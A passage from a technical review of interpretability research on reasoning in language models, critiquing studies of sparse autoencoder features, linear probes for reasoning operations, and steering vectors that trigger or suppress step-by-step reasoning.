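| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

None of the features improved the model's performance. The paper's abstract calls the changes "minimal", which doesn't fit the first two features. GPQA questions have four options, so 13.6% is well below the 25% expected from guessing, and the steered model probably often failed to give a usable answer. These features clearly affect the model's output at this strength, but the fact that steering with a feature breaks the model is little evidence of what the feature represents.

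The two steering results are compatible because they involve different models and differently chosen features. Ma's team used Galichin's autoencoder for the distilled DeepSeek model but selected its own features with Cohen's d, so the 46 features Galichin's team selected have not gone through the injection test or the counterexample search. Those 46 were chosen for activity around ten words, so it would be surprising if most of them passed.

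### Why sparsity might favour cues

Ma and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for expecting cue detectors. They model an activation on reasoning text as

$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

The direction $v_1$ is a cue that appears in every trace, such as "wait". The random vector $g$ stands for everything that varies between traces, such as phrasing and the order of steps. It is spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions, and its squared length averages 1. To isolate the effect of sparsity, they give the autoencoder a perfect dictionary $W$ with one feature for each of the $k$ directions, all of them perpendicular. It then chooses the code $z$ that minimises

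$$|h - Wz|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

where $\lambda$ sets the price of activity. Since the directions are perpendicular, each entry of $z$ can be worked out separately. The best choice is to take the component of $h$ along that direction and shrink it by $\lambda/2$, or set it to zero if it is smaller than that. The cue pays this charge once. The varied part pays it in every direction, and because it is spread so thinly, most of its components fall below the threshold and vanish.

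The theorem puts a limit on how much of the varied part survives. Measured as squared length (its "energy"), the expected amount is at most $b^2\,\Psi(u)$, where

$$\Psi(u) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

If $b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the threshold is 0.1. A typical component is about 0.1 with 100 varied directions, which gives $u = 1$, and 0.033 with 900 directions, which gives $u = 3$. The proof contains an exact formula, which gives much lower values than the bound. For comparison, a cue with the same energy ($a = 1$) shrinks only from 1 to 0.9.

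| Part of the activation | Typical component | Upper bound on surviving energy | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied, 100 directions | 0.1 | 48% | 15% |
| Varied, 900 directions | 0.033 | 0.3% | 0.04% |
| Cue | 1 | – | 81% |

The paper proves a similar result for autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the largest entries instead of charging for activity.

The mathematics correctly shows that the autoencoder favours stable directions, but a stable direction need not represent a word. If reasoning had a steady component of its own, the autoencoder would keep it just as readily. The model excludes this possibility because it represents everything about reasoning except the cue as evenly spread noise.

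Reasoning could easily have more structure than that. It might consist of a moderate number of recurring operations, such as checking a case or carrying a digit, each strongly active at times and otherwise inactive. Sparse autoencoders suit that kind of structure well. The theorem also takes the dictionary as given and doesn't cover how training would choose one. The paper presents the theorem as motivation for its experiments, which seems the right way to read it.

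### How far the refutation reaches

The experiments make a strong case against the common inference that a feature represents reasoning because it is more active on reasoning text. They are much weaker evidence that no feature represents reasoning, mainly because of how the candidate features were chosen.

Mathematics traces and web text differ in subject, format and author as well as in reasoning, so a feature for algebraic vocabulary would score well in this comparison. The results suggest that subject matter had a large influence. In the Gemma 3 models, the top 100 features for the mathematics traces and the top 100 for the general traces had only 11 to 32 in common, whereas a general reasoning feature should have been on both lists. Comparing each trace with a polished solution to the same problem, as Galichin's team did to select its words, would have removed most of the difference in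 subject.

The short passages are another difficulty. The paper describes them both as 64-token chunks and as texts truncated to 64 tokens. If they are mostly the openings of traces, they will contain much restating and planning but little checking or backtracking, which come later. That would help explain why so many of the rejected features detected phrases like "First, I need to".

The selection rules also excluded rare features. Candidates needed an AUROC of at least 0.6, and the perfect backtracking detector described earlier would score only 0.55, because it doesn't activate on 90% of the reasoning passages. The features that were selected were also fairly weak detectors. In Gemma-3-4B, the 100 features with the highest AUROC averaged just 0.67, even though differences in subject could also raise their scores. So it was fairly clear before anyone tried to refute them that these features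 didn't individually track reasoning as a whole.

Perhaps no single feature could meet these criteria. To meet the first, a feature must be reliably active on reasoning in general, which includes algebra, elimination, planning and guessing at motives. These may have little in common inside the model. The counterexample search is also stricter than ordinary evaluation, because three failures of each kind among up to fifty attempts can disqualify a feature, however well it does on typical text. The researchers did not run the same search on a feature with a well-established meaning, so we can't tell how much of the 0 out of 248 result is due to the strict standard rather than to reasoning itself.

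The paper limits its conclusions to single features chosen by contrast. It acknowledges that some features may mix a cue with an aspect of reasoning, and that information about reasoning may be spread over many features or stored in a form that no single feature captures. A linear probe can combine thousands of coordinates, so it could succeed where every individual feature fails, but it needs controls for wording just as much. Whether a feature can make a model start answering step by step is also a separate question, because a feature could trigger reasoning without representing it.

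### Features for longer stretches of text

If the problem is that each feature is computed from a single token, one response is to compute features from more text. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) describes an encoder that reads a whole reasoning step together with everything before it. The decoder reconstructs the step given that earlier text, so the sparse code only needs to carry what the step adds.

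Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, tried a simpler method on Qwen3.5-9B-Base and tested it against the problem that Ma's team had raised. Their "Mean-Chunk" autoencoder averages the activations over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens and then encodes the average. Averaging shrinks whatever changes from word to word, so what persists through the passage becomes the stable part in the theorem's terms. A language model classified 35% of a random sample of Mean-Chunk features as having a meaning that no surface pattern could explain, compared with 17% for a standard autoencoder.

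For the reasoning test, another model wrote 500 passages for each of five relations: cause and effect, planning, backtracking, reasoning from an assumption, and generalising from examples. For each relation, the researchers used 400 passages to choose one feature and held back the other 100. Each held-back passage was then rewritten twice, once to remove the telltale words but keep the relation, and once to remove the relation but keep telltale words.

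The Mean-Chunk feature detected 66% of passages that backtrack without the telltale words, while the features chosen from two token-level autoencoders detected under 5%. This weighs against the earlier results because it shows that a single feature can detect a change of plan in unfamiliar wording, which is close to what the third criterion requires.

The comparison with the token-level features is less fair than it looks, because the rewrites without cues removed the words those features relied on, and the rewrites with cues put such words back in. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and defend the design by saying they want to find reasoning that lacks the usual words. On the original passages, one of the token-level autoencoders had the best detection rate.

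The overall scores are also modest. Each is the average of the detection rate on passages without cues and the rejection rate on passages with cues only, so a detector that never fired would score 50%. The two token-level autoencoders scored 47% and 26%, and three versions of another design, which also predicts the neighbouring passage, scored between 59% and 64%.

The 66% figure also comes from a base model reading short texts about people who change their plans. A feature could detect these texts by representing the topic of changed plans, just as it might represent the topic of volcanoes. Connecting the feature to reasoning would require running the autoencoder on a reasoning model while it solves problems and checking whether the feature activates when the model abandons an approach, including when the model doesn't write that it has.

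## Probes for kinds of reasoning, with and without controls for wording

A linear probe might recognise particular kinds of reasoning even where no single sparse feature tracks reasoning. Two studies from 2026 tested this and reached nearly opposite conclusions. The researchers in one concluded that a probe with a perfect score had learned only the format of the questions, while those in the other concluded that models represent what each step of a trace is doing. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the studies sourced their examples.

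### A perfect score on three benchmarks

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* examines the classical division of reasoning into deduction (working out what must follow), induction (generalising from cases) and abduction (finding the best explanation). The researchers took 250 questions of each kind, using a different benchmark for each kind. The deduction questions came from LogiQA 2.0, a set of logic problems, and the induction questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. The abduction questions came from αNLI, which asks which of two hypotheses better explains a pair of observations. The researchers gave the questions to Qwen3-14B and trained probes to identify the kind of reasoning from the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. The probe at layer 32 of 40 was correct every time.

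The benchmarks also differ in subject, wording and layout. To remove these differences, the researchers predicted each activation from the question's source, its number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe was about 33.5% accurate, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The researchers concluded that format explained the entire separation.

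This is too strong, because every deductive question came from LogiQA and every LogiQA question counted as deductive. The same was true of the other two pairs. The best prediction of an activation from its source alone is the average activation for that source, so subtracting it leaves

$$r_i = h_i - \mu_{\text{source}(i)}$$

Response length changes this a little, as does the type of regression they used, which shrinks its predictions slightly. The number of options adds nothing, since the source already determines it. After the subtraction, all three kinds of reasoning have practically the same average activation, and a logistic probe can do nothing with that. If its weights start at zero and its constants match the class frequencies, the gradient of its loss for class $k$ is

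$$\nabla_{w_k} L = n_k\,(\mu - \mu_k)$$

where $n_k$ is the number of examples in the class, $\mu_k$ is their average and $\mu$ is the overall average. When the averages coincide, the gradient is zero. The loss is convex, so no other weights would fit the training data better, and the probe can only guess.

The method therefore nearly guarantees a drop to chance, whatever the model represents. Suppose one coordinate were 1 for every deductive question and 0 for all others. The LogiQA average would be 1 and the other averages 0, so subtracting each dataset's average would set the coordinate to 0 everywhere. A probe for English and French would fail in the same way if all the English text came from one newspaper and all the French from another.

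The researchers acknowledge that the regression may remove genuine signal. They suggest removing only the option count and response length, but leave that for future work. This would also be hard to interpret, because response length depends partly on how much reasoning the question needs. Because label and source are so tightly linked, neither the 100% nor the 33.5% is good evidence about whether the model represents deduction.

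Their other format checks don't show whether the probe used wording or reasoning. The probe was still nearly perfect when they used only the two benchmarks with four options, so the number of options can't be the whole explanation. A classifier given only the number of options scored 33.3%, which is puzzling. Two options always mean αNLI, so it should have reached 67% by labelling those questions correctly and assigning all the rest to one of the other benchmarks.

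The choice of activations also limits what the study can show about reasoning traces. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning in the visible answer, but the probe used activations from the last prompt token, before the model had written any of that reasoning. At most, the probe could detect what kind of question the prompt contained, or perhaps what the model was preparing to do. The researchers turned thinking off to avoid adding differences in the style of the traces, and they leave open whether activations during thinking have more structure.

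They also tested whether the model reasons differently on the three benchmarks. They compared its responses with written descriptions of the three kinds of reasoning, and the closest description was the intended one 42.5% of the time. They take this to mean that the model uses largely the same strategy on all three. With several hundred responses, random matching would rarely give a figure more than 4 points from 33.3%, so the responses probably do differ somewhat, though this measure is too crude to show why.

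Finally, they steered the model at layer 32 along the difference between two of the class averages, on up to 15 questions it had previously got wrong. This corrected 40% of the answers, compared with an average of 31.7% for random directions of the same size. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the chosen one, which gives

$$p = \frac{5+1}{20+1} \approx 0.286$$

The test had little chance of finding a modest effect. If it used all 15 questions, the difference was between six corrected answers and just under five. With 20 random directions, the lowest possible $p$-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so the chosen direction would have had to beat all of them to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. The random directions were still useful, because without them, correcting 40% of the wrong answers might have looked like a success.

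### Eight operations within the same traces

Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, avoided the problem of sources by taking all their classes from the same traces. They had Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-31B solve mathematical and theorem-based problems, and kept 500 to 700 correct responses for each model and dataset. GPT-5 then divided the traces into passages and labelled each by its function.

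The main analysis uses eight labels adapted from the mathematician George Pólya's *How to Solve It* (1945): extracting given information, translating words into symbols, decomposing the problem, recalling a fact or formula, deduction, algebraic manipulation, arithmetic, and stating the final answer. A single trace can contain all eight, so knowing which problem a passage came from does little to predict its label. The activations also come from the passages rather than the end of the prompt.

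For each passage, the researchers took either the average activation over a window of up to 50 tokens or the activation at the middle token. They scaled the result to length 1, compressed it to 128 numbers, and projected it onto the seven directions that best separate the eight labels in the training set. In this seven-dimensional space, they scored each operation using the difference in means between its passages and all the others.

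They fitted everything on training passages and tested it on others. For Qwen3-8B, 14 of the 608 questions appeared in both sets, which is too few to matter much. Leaving out the projection onto seven directions barely changed this model's score, so the projection did not create the separation.

The researchers compared these probes with two simpler classifiers. One used only the passage's position in the trace, and the other used only how often each word appeared in the passage. The table shows the mean AUROC over the eight operations, using averaged activations.

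| Model | Position only | Word counts only | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.708 | 0.854 | 0.895 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

The activations did best in all three models, but in Qwen2.5-7B they beat word counts by only 0.04. Word counts are also a weak baseline, because they ignore word order and everything before the passage.

More fundamentally, this comparison can't show that the activations contain anything a good reader would miss. GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading the text, so the text contains everything needed to reproduce them, and GPT-5 itself would get a perfect score as a text-only classifier. The activations do evidently contain more information than word counts.

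### Testing for telltale words

Jeong and colleagues also checked whether the probes depended on a few characteristic words. For each operation, they listed the 5% of words most strongly associated with it in the training passages. They then tested the probes on new passages that contained words from a rival operation's list. The average AUROC was 0.919 for Qwen3-8B and 0.884 for Qwen2.5-7B.

This result is encouraging because inserted tokens were enough to activate many of the sparse features that Ma and colleagues studied. However, the selected passages could also contain words typical of their own operation. The test therefore shows that a few misleading words don't usually make the probe misclassify a passage, but not that it can classify passages without the helpful words.

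A stricter test compared passages in threes. For a passage $A$, the researchers found a passage $B$ with similar words but a different operation, and a passage $C$ with the same operation but dissimilar words. If $s(x)$ is the score of passage $x$ for $A$'s operation, the comparison is

$$\Delta_A = |s(A) - s(B)| - |s(A) - s(C)|$$

This is positive when the probe places $A$ closer to the passage that shares its operation than to the one that shares its words. The median was positive for all eight operations, but the confidence interval included zero for recall, algebraic manipulation and arithmetic. The evidence is weakest for these three, which make up much of the work in solving a mathematics problem.

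Arithmetic might also stand out only because it contains many digits. To test this, the team looked only at passages in which 50% to 75% of the tokens were digits or mathematical symbols. The average AUROC was still 0.917, but the AUROC for arithmetic was only 0.816, and the test covered just 49 passages and five of the operations. Position in the trace explained little of the result, since the average AUROC was between 0.916 and 0.973 within each fifth of the trace.

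The researchers also compared the activations for common words such as "so", "the" and "of" in passages with different labels. These activations overlapped in the early layers of Qwen3-8B but gradually separated by operation in the middle layers.

The Qwen3-8B probes worked on two other benchmarks without retraining, averaging 0.938 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.948 on MATH-500. Together, these checks make it unlikely that the probes rely on a few telltale words or on patterns specific to one dataset. The models seem to represent something about a passage's function.

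Distinguishing kinds of reasoning may be part of understanding text in general. Llama-3-8B, which was not trained as a reasoning model, averaged 0.958 under the same procedure, though with fewer test passages. Reading someone else's solution presumably also requires distinguishing a recalled formula from a calculation.

The probes are also of little use for judging whether a step is sound, because they still classify an invalid deduction as a deduction. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, they averaged 0.955 on passages with factual errors and 0.971 on passages without them. The probes could give an overseer a useful index of a long trace, but they would not show which steps are sound or which the model relied on.

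### Blocking the preceding text

To see where the signal comes from, Jeong and colleagues ran the models again on the same traces but stopped the first token of a passage from attending to the 30 tokens before it. This generally lowered the token's score for the correct operation, so the signal came partly from earlier text. Blocking a random stretch of earlier text usually had a smaller effect. Recall was an exception, perhaps because the cue for recalling a formula can appear much earlier in the problem.

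This experiment does intervene on the model, but the result isn't very surprising. When a passage begins with "So", it's hard to tell from that word alone whether arithmetic or a final answer will follow. The preceding text helps to predict it, as it would in an essay or a recipe. The experiment measured the effect on the probe's score, not on the solution, so it doesn't show that the model uses the representation to solve the problem.

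The team tried to test whether the effect was specific to reasoning by labelling passages from the first *Harry Potter* novel as questions, responses, assertions, speculation or information. Blocking the preceding text did not lower the probe's scores on these passages overall, but the scores were already barely above chance and had little room to fall. The average AUROC across layers was 0.551, compared with 0.936 for reasoning with the same number of examples. A better comparison would use ordinary text whose labels are as easy to read from the activations as the reasoning labels.

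To check the quality of the labels, seven people, including three of the study's authors, labelled 84 passages, with three people labelling each one. All three agreed on 50 passages, and at least two agreed on 81. GPT-5 matched the human majority on 64 of the 84, or 76.2% (a kappa of 0.715).

Although random labelling mistakes would normally make a probe look worse than it is, consistent ones could make it look better. If GPT-5 tended to label any passage containing "therefore" as a deduction, a probe could improve its score by learning to detect that word. Scoring the probes against human labels would help, but a reliable estimate for each operation would require many more than 84 passages.

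### One direction for reasoning and recall

A year earlier, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made a bolder claim in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They compared questions that need reasoning with questions that need recall by taking the difference in mean activations at the last prompt token, in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and their instruction-tuned versions. The reasoning questions included mathematics problems in several languages, and the recall questions included factual trivia and a Chinese humanities exam. They also used scores from GPT-4o to divide MMLU-Pro questions between the two groups.

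One direction separated the groups across subjects, languages and question formats. On MMLU-Pro, a question's position along this direction correlated with the reasoning score GPT-4o gave it, with a rank correlation of 0.84 in LLaMA3-8B and 0.75 in Mistral-7B. Hong and colleagues argue that superficial word patterns couldn't explain this. The range of languages makes any particular word an unlikely explanation, but numbers could still be one, because mathematics problems contain them in every language.

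GPT-4o also scored the questions partly on whether they contained numbers. It was told to add 0.5 if a question contained numerical values or percentages, and 0.3 for each calculation it required. Any score above 0.5 counted as reasoning. The instructions put "the inference of humanities knowledge" at the low end of the scale, with factual recall. One worked example is a legal question that scores only 0.35, even though it requires multi-step reasoning according to the accompanying explanation. A direction that tracked numbers and calculation would correlate well with these scores even if it had nothing to do with reasoning in law or history.

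In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) tested the claim on Qwen3-0.6B with simpler baselines. When the reasoning questions came from MATH-500 and the recall questions from PopQA, a classifier given only the question's length reached an AUROC of 0.994. Nabi then combined four datasets and matched the reasoning and recall questions for length, which left 400 questions.

| Classifier | AUROC on the matched questions |
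|---|---|
| Question length | 0.665 |
| Words in the question | 0.991 |
| Best single direction in the activations | 1.000 |

The single direction separated the questions perfectly, which supports that part of the claim for these datasets. But the words alone separated them almost as well, so there was little room to test whether the activations add anything. Nabi therefore describes the direction as separating two groups of tasks, and doesn't claim that it is a causal axis of reasoning.

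The single direction also performed as well as a probe using all 1,024 coordinates. But one direction can combine several cues, as in the two-number example, and if the cues nearly always occur together, their sum can separate the groups as well as any probe. The result therefore doesn't support Nabi's argument against a mixture of cues such as length, topic and format.

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a probe of this kind on Gemma-2-2B using HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and TriviaQA, whose questions usually require one. They chose two general-knowledge datasets partly to control for syntax. They then traced which sparse features contributed to the probe's score on each question.

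One feature contributed on 71 reasoning questions and no recall questions. It responded to comparisons between two alternatives, such as "formal or casual" and "fiction from nonfiction". The probe was therefore partly detecting how questions were phrased, despite the researchers' attempt to rule that out. Other features varied from question to question, so this one doesn't explain the whole score. Comparing two things may also take an extra reasoning step, which would explain why this phrasing is more common in questions labeled as reasoning.

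Steering provides the best evidence for a more substantial role. When Hong and colleagues added their direction, accuracy on the reasoning part of MMLU-Pro rose from 29.2% to 44.7% in Gemma2-9B. Subtracting it raised accuracy on the recall part from 37.5% to 50.1%. Gains on grade-school mathematics were much smaller, at 0.8 to 4.1 points across the four models. The team used validation questions to tune the steering strength separately for each dataset, and did not report a comparison with random directions.

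A random direction would be unlikely to help one of the two kinds of question when added and the other when subtracted, so this one probably affects something relevant, though not necessarily reasoning. The models were limited to 200 tokens, and a change in how much they wrote before answering might help one kind of question and hurt the other.

The team also tested steering on 184 questions that LLaMA3-8B had answered wrongly and whose position along the direction disagreed with GPT-4o's score. Steering the model towards the side that matched the score corrected 21% of the answers. Because every answer was wrong to begin with, steering could not lower accuracy. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, steering along random directions corrected 31.7%, though on questions with fewer options. The 21% is hard to interpret without a comparison to random directions on the same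 questions.

Even a well-supported direction might need replacing after further training. Nabi compared the original Qwen3-0.6B with a version trained by reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics. A new direction fitted to the trained model again separated the questions perfectly, but its cosine similarity with the old one averaged only 0.45 across layers. Nabi tested each direction only on the model it came from, so the old one might still have worked on the trained model, since many different directions can separate groups that are this far apart.

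### Controls for a convincing probe study

A study would need to address these problems to show that a probe detects a kind of reasoning and not the wording that accompanies it.

1. Every class should come from the same sources, preferably the same traces. For the role probes, Ye and colleagues went further and put identical text under every tag. That isn't possible here, because different operations need different text.

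2. Before regressing out a cue, researchers should check how well it predicts the label on its own. If it predicts the label perfectly, removing it will also remove any linear trace of the label.

3. The text-only baseline should be a capable reader, such as a small language model fine-tuned on everything up to the token being probed. Running the same probe on another model's activations as it reads the trace would also show whether the signal is specific to the model that wrote it.

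4. The test set should separate the cue from the label. For Hong's direction, it could include recall questions with numbers ("Who was the 16th president of the United States?") and logic puzzles without any. If half of each class contained numbers, a detector that responded only to their presence would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

5. Some sources should stay out of training altogether. A probe that works on an unfamiliar benchmark is less likely to have learned the habits of one dataset, although cues such as digits can transfer as well.

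6. Steering needs random directions of the same size, and enough questions to detect a realistic effect. With 200 random directions, $p$ could be as low as 0.005. Reliably distinguishing a 40% correction rate from 31.7% would take roughly 500 questions in each condition, assuming separate sets of questions and the usual standards (a 5% significance level and 80% power).

7. For claims about process, the labels must come from something other than reading the text. Researchers could alter individual steps, see which changes affect the answer, and train a probe to distinguish influential steps from similar-looking ones that made no difference.

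The last requirement is the hardest to meet, because a model may recompute an altered result, but it is also the most relevant to monitoring. GPT-5 could give the same label to a deduction that the model used and an identically worded one that it wrote only for show, so training a probe on such labels does not optimize it to distinguish the two.

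## Interventions that start or suppress reasoning

A probe can read a quantity that has no effect on what the model does next. A speedometer tracks a car's speed very well, but moving the needle by hand won't make the car go faster. Steering can show whether an activation has such an effect. In the notation of causal inference, a probe estimates the first of these probabilities and steering estimates the second:

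$$P(\text{reasoning} \mid x \text{ is high}) \qquad\qquad P(\text{reasoning} \mid \mathrm{do}(x \text{ is high}))$$

Here $x$ is the activation along some direction, and "do" means that the experimenter set it. If the second probability is high, the later layers evidently respond to $x$, but $x$ may never reach the value the experimenter set without intervention.

### Raising one feature at the first token

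He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, looked for features that make a model reason even when the prompt tells it not to. They did this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model.

1. They asked the model 1,000 questions from the GSM8K training set in two ways. One prompt told it to answer directly without explanations. The other told it to think step by step and outlined three steps.

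2. They passed the layer-19 activation at the first generated token through a sparse autoencoder and averaged each feature over the questions, separately for the two prompts. The features whose averages differed most became candidates.

3. They raised each candidate in turn under the direct prompt and kept those that consistently helped. For this model they settled on one, feature 8629.

4. On new questions, again with the direct prompt, they raised that feature at the first token only and let the model continue by itself.

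Step 2 is the kind of contrastive selection that Ma and colleagues showed to favour surface cues, so most of the weight falls on steps 3 and 4. The change to the feature is

$$\tilde a_k = a_k + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}|a_k|$$

where $a_k$ is the feature's value before the autoencoder sets low values to zero, $\mathbb{E}|a_k|$ is its typical size, and $\alpha$ is the strength, 15 for this model. Adding to the value at this stage can turn on a feature that was off. Because the autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly, the team decoded the features with and without the change and added only the difference to the model's own activation.

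Under the direct prompt, the unsteered model got 24.5% of the GSM8K test questions right and wrote 17 tokens on average. Raising the feature at a single token increased these figures to 73.3% and 83 tokens. Step-by-step prompting gave 79.3% and 234 tokens, so raising the feature achieved about 89% of the accuracy gain from step-by-step prompting. The other models gave broadly similar results. The team raised one feature in each Llama model, five in each Qwen3 model and ten in each Gemma model.

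| Model | Direct: accuracy (tokens) | Direct, steered | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5% (17) | 73.3% (83) | 79.3% (234) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7% (12) | 88.8% (53) | 96.1% (268) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9% (14) | 60.6% (357) | 59.7% (400) |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% (32) | 60.0% (141) | 61.1% (421) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4% (6) | 74.0% (243) | 78.1% (193) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2% (5) | 70.9% (101) | 92.7% (181) |

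These effects are large, and they depend on which features are changed. In ten runs with randomly chosen features from the same layer, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 26.1% and 29 tokens. The team chose its features using training questions, so selection can't explain the improvement on the test set.

He and colleagues also tried the plain difference in mean activations between the two prompts. It did much worse in all three models they tested, and in some cases failed entirely. They think the plain difference mixes reasoning with formatting and verbosity. That may be right, but the comparison was uneven because they tested the sparse features one at a time and kept those that worked, while they tuned only the strength of the plain difference.

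### A reasoning state or a cue to write steps

These results could mean that the feature puts the model into a latent reasoning state, in which it computes differently and, as one consequence, writes out steps. They could also mean that the feature only makes the model write steps, which then improve the answer just as they would if the user had asked for them.

The title of an earlier version of the paper included the phrase "latent computational mode", which suggests the first reading. The current title mentions only triggering chain of thought. The earlier version's main text used the feature's stronger activation on step-by-step prompts as evidence that it indicates a reasoning mode. The current version moves that analysis to an appendix and focuses instead on suppression and the comparison with the plain difference. The earlier version already included a disclaimer that the features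 might not be isolated reasoning mechanisms.

The lengths in the table favour the second reading. Steered answers were far longer than direct answers in every model. They were mostly shorter than step-by-step answers, which the team presents as a gain in efficiency, but the comparison with direct answers is the one that tests for a latent state. If the feature improved the computation itself, some of the improvement should appear without extra text, and these results don't isolate such a gain.

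Steering also made the models write more when it did not improve their accuracy. On a logical deduction task, Llama-3.3-70B's responses grew from 7 tokens to 40, while its accuracy went from 94.0% to 93.6%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3-4B's responses grew from 8 tokens to 418, and its accuracy fell from 32.8% to 27.7%. Across the six models, steering raised GPQA accuracy in two and lowered it in four. The larger gain was 3 points, or about six questions out of 198.

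He and colleagues note that step-by-step prompting doesn't help on GPQA either. It lowered accuracy in all six models, and in five of them to below the 25% expected from guessing. The cause is probably a token limit rather than the nature of the questions. The two Qwen3 models averaged 508 and 510 tokens under step-by-step prompting, with very little variation, so nearly all their responses must have hit a limit of about 512 tokens, many of them presumably before reaching an answer. When the team tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with a much higher limit, direct answers scored 34.3%, steered answers 41.4% and ordinary reasoning 42.9%. The steered answers averaged 3,742 tokens. So the feature may well help on GPQA when the model has room to finish, which again suggests that the benefit comes from the reasoning text.

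The feature's effect on the first word supports the same conclusion. In a GSM8K example, Llama's most likely first tokens under the direct prompt included "$", "16" and "12". With the feature raised, the top choice was "Let", as in "Let's". When feature 8629 was raised at a later token instead, the effect fell off sharply after the first position and soon almost vanished, because the model had already begun its answer.

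The opening word alone can strongly affect a model's reasoning. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) finds that GSM8K traces beginning with "Okay" or "Alright" are much longer on average than those beginning with "To" or "First". The difference persists when the researchers force the opening, so question difficulty alone doesn't explain it. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that similarly small changes to the opening can switch a model between straightforward and backtracking solutions, with large differences in performance.

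*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) is probably the clearest example of switching reasoning on. They froze the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used reinforcement learning to train a single vector, which they added to the output of one layer. At the last layer, the vector closed over half of the gap between the original model and a fully trained one on six mathematics benchmarks. No layers come after the last one, so this vector can only change which tokens the model picks, not start any hidden computation. Any better reasoning has to come from the model reading those tokens back.

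The vector mainly made "To" more likely as the first token. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without steering, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, which is about 75% of the vector's gain and more than a third of the gain from full training. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the corresponding word was "Step", and the effect was weaker.

A vector one layer earlier did better than the last-layer vector. In the Qwen model, it worked largely through the final layer's feed-forward part. It shifted the model towards "To" and towards words like "calculations" rather than "solution", which may have discouraged the model from finishing too early. So some gains involve more than the first token, though much of what the researchers could trace here was still a change in wording. He et al. steered at a middle or later layer, which leaves more room for hidden effects. The equivalent check would be to start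 Llama's answer with "Let" and measure how much of the 49-point gain appears.

Two of the team's own experiments appear to support the first interpretation. In one, text formatted like reasoning activated the feature less than a direct prompt did, so the feature probably doesn't detect the appearance of step-by-step text. But both interpretations predict this result, because a feature that triggers step-by-step writing need not respond to steps the model reads.

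Suppressing 25 features in Qwen3-4B under step-by-step prompting cut GSM8K accuracy from 61.1% to 12.1%, but the outputs stayed long. If these features only controlled whether the model writes out steps, suppressing them should have returned it to short direct answers, which were right 34.5% of the time. The features must therefore do something else as well.

The suppressed features may contribute to reasoning, or to ordinary competent writing. The team's comparison with random features tested raising features, not suppressing 25 of them. The token limit may also matter, because a model that takes longer to reach an answer will hit the limit more often. It would help to find the first mistake in each output produced under suppression, since coherent prose with bad arithmetic would suggest a different problem from loops or unfinished sentences.

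A more direct test of the two readings would be to raise the feature and make the model answer at once, for instance by beginning its response with "The answer is", as Lei and colleagues did. If accuracy still rose well above 24.5%, the feature would be improving computation the model doesn't write out. If it didn't, the gain from steering would come from the written steps. For now, the switch reading seems to better explain how steering starts reasoning, though it doesn't explain the suppression result.

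### A direction taken from the base model

Steering can also change smaller decisions within a reasoning trace, such as when to give up on an approach. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, using three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. Adding a difference-in-means direction for backtracking, expressing uncertainty or testing an example made that behaviour more common on 50 new tasks, and subtracting it made the behaviour less common.

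Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, asked where the backtracking direction comes from, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. The distilled model wrote traces for 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the sentences that backtrack. The researchers then ran both models over these traces. To get a direction from each model, they averaged its layer 10 activations from 13 to 8 tokens before each backtracking sentence, usually around the start of the previous sentence, and subtracted the overall average.

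Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model made it backtrack much more, about as much as adding the reasoning model's own direction did. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, which means roughly 55% of each one's squared length lies along the other, so calling them the same representation slightly overstates their similarity.

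Ward and colleagues conclude that reasoning training makes use of a representation the base model already had. It may represent a more abstract concept than backtracking, perhaps something like doubt about the current approach, which the base model represents but does not act on. The same vector had a strong effect in one network and none in its close relative, which shows that a direction's effect depends on the layers that read it.

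They measured backtracking mainly by counting "wait" and "hmm", so the direction might just promote those words. To check, they multiplied it by the matrix that turns the last layer's activations into token scores. The base model's direction did not favour "wait" or "but". Directions from later layers did, but they were less effective for steering. Since steering with the layer-10 direction does produce "wait", it must raise the word's probability through its effect on later layers.

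It is less certain how often the extra "waits" signal real changes of mind. GPT-4o judged 63% of the sentences with the keyword to be backtracking without steering, and about 48% at the two highest steering strengths. The researchers' own reading put the figure at around 83%. GPT-4o sometimes labeled real backtracking as something else, such as uncertainty, so the true rate is probably between its estimate and theirs.

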